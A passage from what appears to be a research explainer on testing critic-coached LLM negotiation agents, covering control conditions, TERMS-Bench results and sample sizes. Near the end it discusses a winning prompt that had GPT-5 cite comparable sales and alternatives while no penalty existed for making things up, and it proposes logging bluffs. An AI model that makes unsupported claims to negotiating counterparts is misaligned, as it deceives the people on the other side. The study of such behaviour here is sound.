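A high agreement rate doesn't guarantee good deals. Models in the weakest group agreed nearly every time, but almost a fifth of their negotiations ended in a contract that lost money for one side. For GPT-4o-mini, the share was 36%. The 15.4% loss associated with that model is lost surplus, not a rate of failed deals. All nine models together had 24 failures, so GPT-4o-mini can't have failed in more than 10% of its 240 negotiations. A critic that only urges its player to close could raise the agreement rate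 by adding contracts that lose money, as could a score that rewards any purchase.

Failed deals accounted for about a quarter of the surplus that the nine models missed. Most of the rest came from poor terms, such as ordering the wrong quantity. In a balloon sale, there is no quantity to choose and the price only divides the surplus between the two sides, so failed deals account for far more of the lost surplus. One player can gain even when the pair's total surplus falls. The lamp seller came out ahead at $17 with a deal rate of 80%, but the buyer's expected surplus dropped from $4.75 to $2.40.

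Deals that close late can also lose value. The models needed 2.98 offers on average, more than twice the theoretical number. The prompts assigned each side a cost of waiting, and when the researchers applied it, the models kept only 66% of the possible surplus, compared with 96% in theory. The researchers treat this as a stress test, since two models can exchange offers in seconds. The delay would matter more to a shop with human customers, who may leave after refusing three offers.

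## Testing whether the critic made the difference

A seller can earn more after advice even if the advice was worthless, because it has also seen a finished negotiation and promised to beat that price. The critic's contribution is only how much more a coached seller earns than an otherwise identical seller without the critic.

### Five versions of the second round

Suppose the lamp seller plays one round with no history, and the experimenter saves the transcript. Five copies of the seller then play a second round. All five have the transcript in their prompts, but the rest of the prompt differs:

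| Version | Added to the prompt | If the coached seller earns more than this one, the gain isn't just from |
|---|---|---|
| Replay only | Nothing | Having seen an earlier round |
| Target only | An instruction to beat the last result | Having a target |
| Generic advice | The target and three tips from a fixed list | Having some sensible advice |
| Borrowed advice | The target and the critic's advice on another seller's round | The critic's general knowledge of bargaining |
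| Coached | The target and the critic's advice on this round | – |

Borrowed advice, which the critic wrote for a different seller, is the strictest control because it has the same author, style and length. "Come down a dollar at a time" suits a seller that dropped from $20 to $16 in one step, but not one that lost the buyer by refusing to lower its price. If sellers do as well with borrowed advice as with their own, the critic didn't need to read their transcripts. The advice might still be useful, but it could be written once, without paying for a critic after every round.

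The published studies include few of these controls. Fu and colleagues used only one, generic advice, which consisted of random human suggestions. They never ran the target without advice, so their data can't separate the effect of having any advice from the effect of the critic's particular advice. Mangla and colleagues compared coached players with uncoached ones, which shows the effect of having some advice. But the critic was told not to mention any price from the dialogue and to suggest a recognised tactic such as anchoring, so much of its advice would probably have suited any sale.

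Liu and colleagues came closest to testing the target-only version. Their players saw their past rounds and had instructions to improve, but mostly did not improve. That experiment had no coached player for comparison. The *ACE* trial had a replay-only control, in which one group of people bargained a second time with no feedback, but the simulation with language models had no such group. None of these studies tried borrowed advice.

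A missing control can change the conclusion. Oh and colleagues also tested a prompt that only asked about the seller, and it worked slightly better than the MERIT formula. Without that test, they could have credited their buyers' gains to the formula.

### Running the trial

1. Draw a new cost for the seller and a new limit for the buyer in every round, and tell each side only its own. Leave some rounds without a workable price.
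2. Play the first round and save the transcript.
3. Give all five versions the same second sale, with the same new limits. State the target as profit, since "more than $16" is a poor target if the next lamp costs $18.
4. Mix the order of the five versions, so that an update to the model halfway through affects them all.
5. Repeat the second round against rivals the player has not met.
6. Before starting, choose the main comparison and the number of rounds.

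The last step matters because there are four controls, and four independent comparisons at the usual 5% level would produce at least one false alarm 19% of the time. The natural main comparison is coached against target only for a claim that the critic helped, and coached against borrowed advice for a claim that it helped by reading the negotiation.

Surplus and the break-even rule both depend on set limits, and those limits also have to change between rounds. Otherwise, a seller that sold to a buyer for $17 could improve in the next round just by using the fact that the same buyer can pay at least $17. Liu and colleagues checked for this by redrawing the seller's cost every round. The buyer that simulated its opponent kept its advantage, so it had learned more than one seller's cost.

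The rival's limit must stay hidden from the critic as well as the player. Otherwise the critic could pass it on, and the player's share would jump. In *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) revealed the rival's limit to GPT-5, and its share jumped.

An agent advised by a critic should also be tested against unfamiliar opponents, because it may learn only how to beat one. In the tariff talks of *TradeWar*, the agent built by Kong and colleagues scored higher than the other agents against three of four opponents. Against the fourth, which followed simple rules, it scored 63.1, while an agent with only a memory scored 65.4. Each pairing played five games in each order, so that reversal could be chance, but testing against a single opponent could miss such a result. By contrast, the buyer trained in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement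 Learning with Verifiable Rewards* kept its advantage against both stronger and hostile sellers.

### TERMS-Bench

TERMS-Bench, which Zhang and colleagues released in May 2026, shows what an evaluator can measure when it knows everything about the rival. The rival is a program that bargains with a language model for up to ten exchanges. It has a private limit, a degree of urgency and an attitude (conciliatory, neutral or aggressive). GPT-5.2 writes the rival's messages, but only after the program has chosen the price.

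The rival has six styles. The first four differ in whether it reacts weakly or strongly to the player's recent concessions and whether its tone reveals its attitude. The fifth is noisy, and in the sixth the rival plays hardball. Each style appears in three situations: an ordinary sale, one where the rival is in a hurry, and one with no workable price. Every model plays 100 rounds of each combination of style and situation, or 1,800 in total, half as buyer and half as seller. All the models face the same limits and rivals.

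Zhang and colleagues tested 13 models and three simple programs that always concede a fixed share of the distance to their own limit. The table covers the 1,200 rounds with a workable price. A failed round counts as zero, so "surplus taken" is the player's expected share. The last column, calculated from the published averages, is what the player left to the rival in completed deals.

| Player | Deal rate | Surplus taken | Surplus left to the rival |
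|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.3% | 69.4% | 29.9% |
| GLM-5.1 | 95.1% | 68.6% | 26.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.2% | 66.0% | 32.2% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 99.8% | 64.0% | 35.8% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 99.7% | 63.9% | 35.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 97.5% | 61.8% | 35.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.2% | 60.6% | 38.6% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 98.2% | 60.4% | 37.8% |
| Grok 4.20 | 99.1% | 60.1% | 39.0% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 97.1% | 59.7% | 37.4% |
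| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 53.1% | 46.3% |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 99.9% | 52.2% | 47.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 52.2% | 18.9% | 33.3% |
| Program conceding 30% | 99.9% | 38.7% | 61.2% |

Apart from GPT-4o-mini, the models closed nearly every possible deal, but their shares of the surplus ranged from 52% to 69%. Doubao had the highest deal rate and the second-lowest share. GLM-5.1 lost more deals than any other frontier model but still came second. Judged by deal rate alone, Doubao and the simple program would have looked equally good.

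The evaluator can also see how each model lost surplus. Opus 4.6 missed about 31% of the surplus, nearly all through price, so a critic should help it hold out for more. GPT-4o-mini lost 48% through failed deals alone and needs different advice. The evaluator can also check the players' reported guesses about the rival. The frontier models' guesses did not improve over the ten exchanges, and a critic might be able to fix that.

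The models ranked in much the same order when Zhang and colleagues used price data for real Amazon products, with a rank correlation of 0.90 across 11 models. But the rival was the same program in both tests, and it is unusually tolerant of a firm player. It walks out only in the second half of the negotiation, and only over an offer beyond its limit. A human buyer might well reject a price of $17 and leave, even if they could pay $20. The rival also concedes less after the player makes large concessions, so a critic's advice to concede in small steps partly reflects the program's rules.

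The program bases its decisions on prices and timing, so the player's pleas and bluffs can't affect them. TERMS-Bench is therefore a poor test of persuasion, but it can measure firmness separately. When GPT-5 earned more there with a critic's prompt, the gain had to come from its offers and its choices about when to accept or leave.

All 13 models took 1 to 6 percentage points less from rivals whose tone revealed their attitude than from similar rivals with a neutral tone, and 12 of the 13 took more as sellers than as buyers. A trial should therefore keep the rival's tone and the player's role the same across all five versions.

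The critic experiment in TERMS-Bench had one good control. GPT-5's original prompt already contained three simple tips, so the experiment compared the critic's advice with generic advice, though the generic advice was much shorter. There was no control that used borrowed advice. The noisy and hardball styles could also easily have been left out of practice and saved for the test.

### How many rounds it takes

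Suppose the advice lowers the deal rate from p₁ to p₂, and p̄ is the average of the two. To have an 80% chance of detecting the fall at the 5% level, with independent groups, each version needs

n = [1.96√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

rounds. For a fall from 95% to 90%, that is about 435.

| Deal rate falls from 95% to | Rounds needed per version |
|---|---|
| 93% | about 2,200 |
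| 90% | about 435 |
| 87% | about 200 |
| 80% | about 75 |

With 200 rounds per version, the number in the longer balloon test, an experimenter can reliably detect a fall in the deal rate only if it drops to about 87% or lower. With the 20 rounds of the laptop test, it would have to drop to about 60%.

Detecting a change in price takes far fewer rounds. If prices have a standard deviation of $2, detecting a difference of d dollars takes about 63/d² deals per version, or 63 deals for $1 and 250 for 50 cents. A test can therefore easily detect a higher price but miss a fall in surplus. For the lamp seller whose price rises from $15 to $17 while its deal rate falls from 95% to 60%, fewer than 20 deals per version are enough to detect the $2 rise. Its expected surplus falls from $4.75 to $4.20, but detecting that takes about 500 rounds per version, because the difference is small and the failed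 rounds, which count as zero, make surplus vary more.

Comparing two kinds of advice is even harder. For GPT-3.5-turbo, the critic's suggestions beat random human ones by 20 cents, and confirming a difference that small would take nearly 1,600 deals for each kind. Fu and colleagues played 500 rounds, enough to reliably detect only a difference of about 35 cents, or slightly more after leaving out failed deals. They found the two kinds comparable, but either could still have a modest advantage.

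Starting all five versions from the same transcript and the same sale can reduce the number of rounds needed. If the results of matched rounds have a correlation of 0.5, half as many rounds are enough. Random variation in the models' wording may make the correlation much lower, so it is best to measure it in a small pilot first.

Other designs need more rounds than the formula suggests. Five rounds from one run share the same accumulating advice, so 200 runs of five rounds give less information than 1,000 independent rounds. TERMS-Bench measured one finished prompt very precisely with 1,800 test rounds, but estimating how often the critic would write one that good requires restarting the whole loop several times.

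A trial of five versions with 500 rounds each, or 2,500 rounds in total, would have cost about $600 at May 2023 GPT-4 prices, not counting the first rounds and the critic. Cost is therefore a weak reason for leaving out the controls.

### Settings to start with

Expected surplus in dollars is a good score for the player, with zero for a failed round and a negative score for a deal beyond the player's limit. Zhang and colleagues used a similar score, based on the share of the surplus instead of dollars, to choose GPT-5's prompt, and the player's results improved. Nobody has run the same critic once with this score and once with the price alone, so the claim that this score works better than a price target rests on reasoning.

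The critic should see failed rounds scored as zeros too. Mangla and colleagues did this, and their coached sellers still lost the most deals under the ten-turn limit, so zeros alone may not be enough. They didn't test a critic that never saw the zeros, which might have done worse. It also seems sensible to tell the critic after a round if no price could have worked, so it doesn't treat a correct refusal as a mistake. If the limits change every round, this reveals nothing useful about the next round.

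Experimenters could keep the advice from the best round instead of the last. One good price may only reflect a generous buyer, so they should judge advice by its average over fresh rounds. Even then, luck inflates the top score. If five sets of advice are equally good and each gets 100 trial rounds with a standard deviation of $3, the best will look about 35 cents better than it is. Zhang and colleagues avoided this by using 72 rounds for practice, 144 for choosing a prompt and another 1,800 for the final test. Selection worked in that study and in *MEMO* when combined with other techniques, but neither study compared it with keeping the latest advice.

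A final check is to log every claim the player makes that its private facts don't support, both before and after advice, using the coding scheme for bluffs. Ying and colleagues counted false claims this way in their bidding game, but no one has tested whether keeping such a log improves a bargaining loop. A log would be useful in cases like TERMS-Bench, where the winning prompt told GPT-5 to mention comparable sales, demand and alternatives. Because words did not affect the rival's decisions, the practice rounds could not have shown that this advice worked. The score also had no penalty for making things up, so it would not have revealed a lie.
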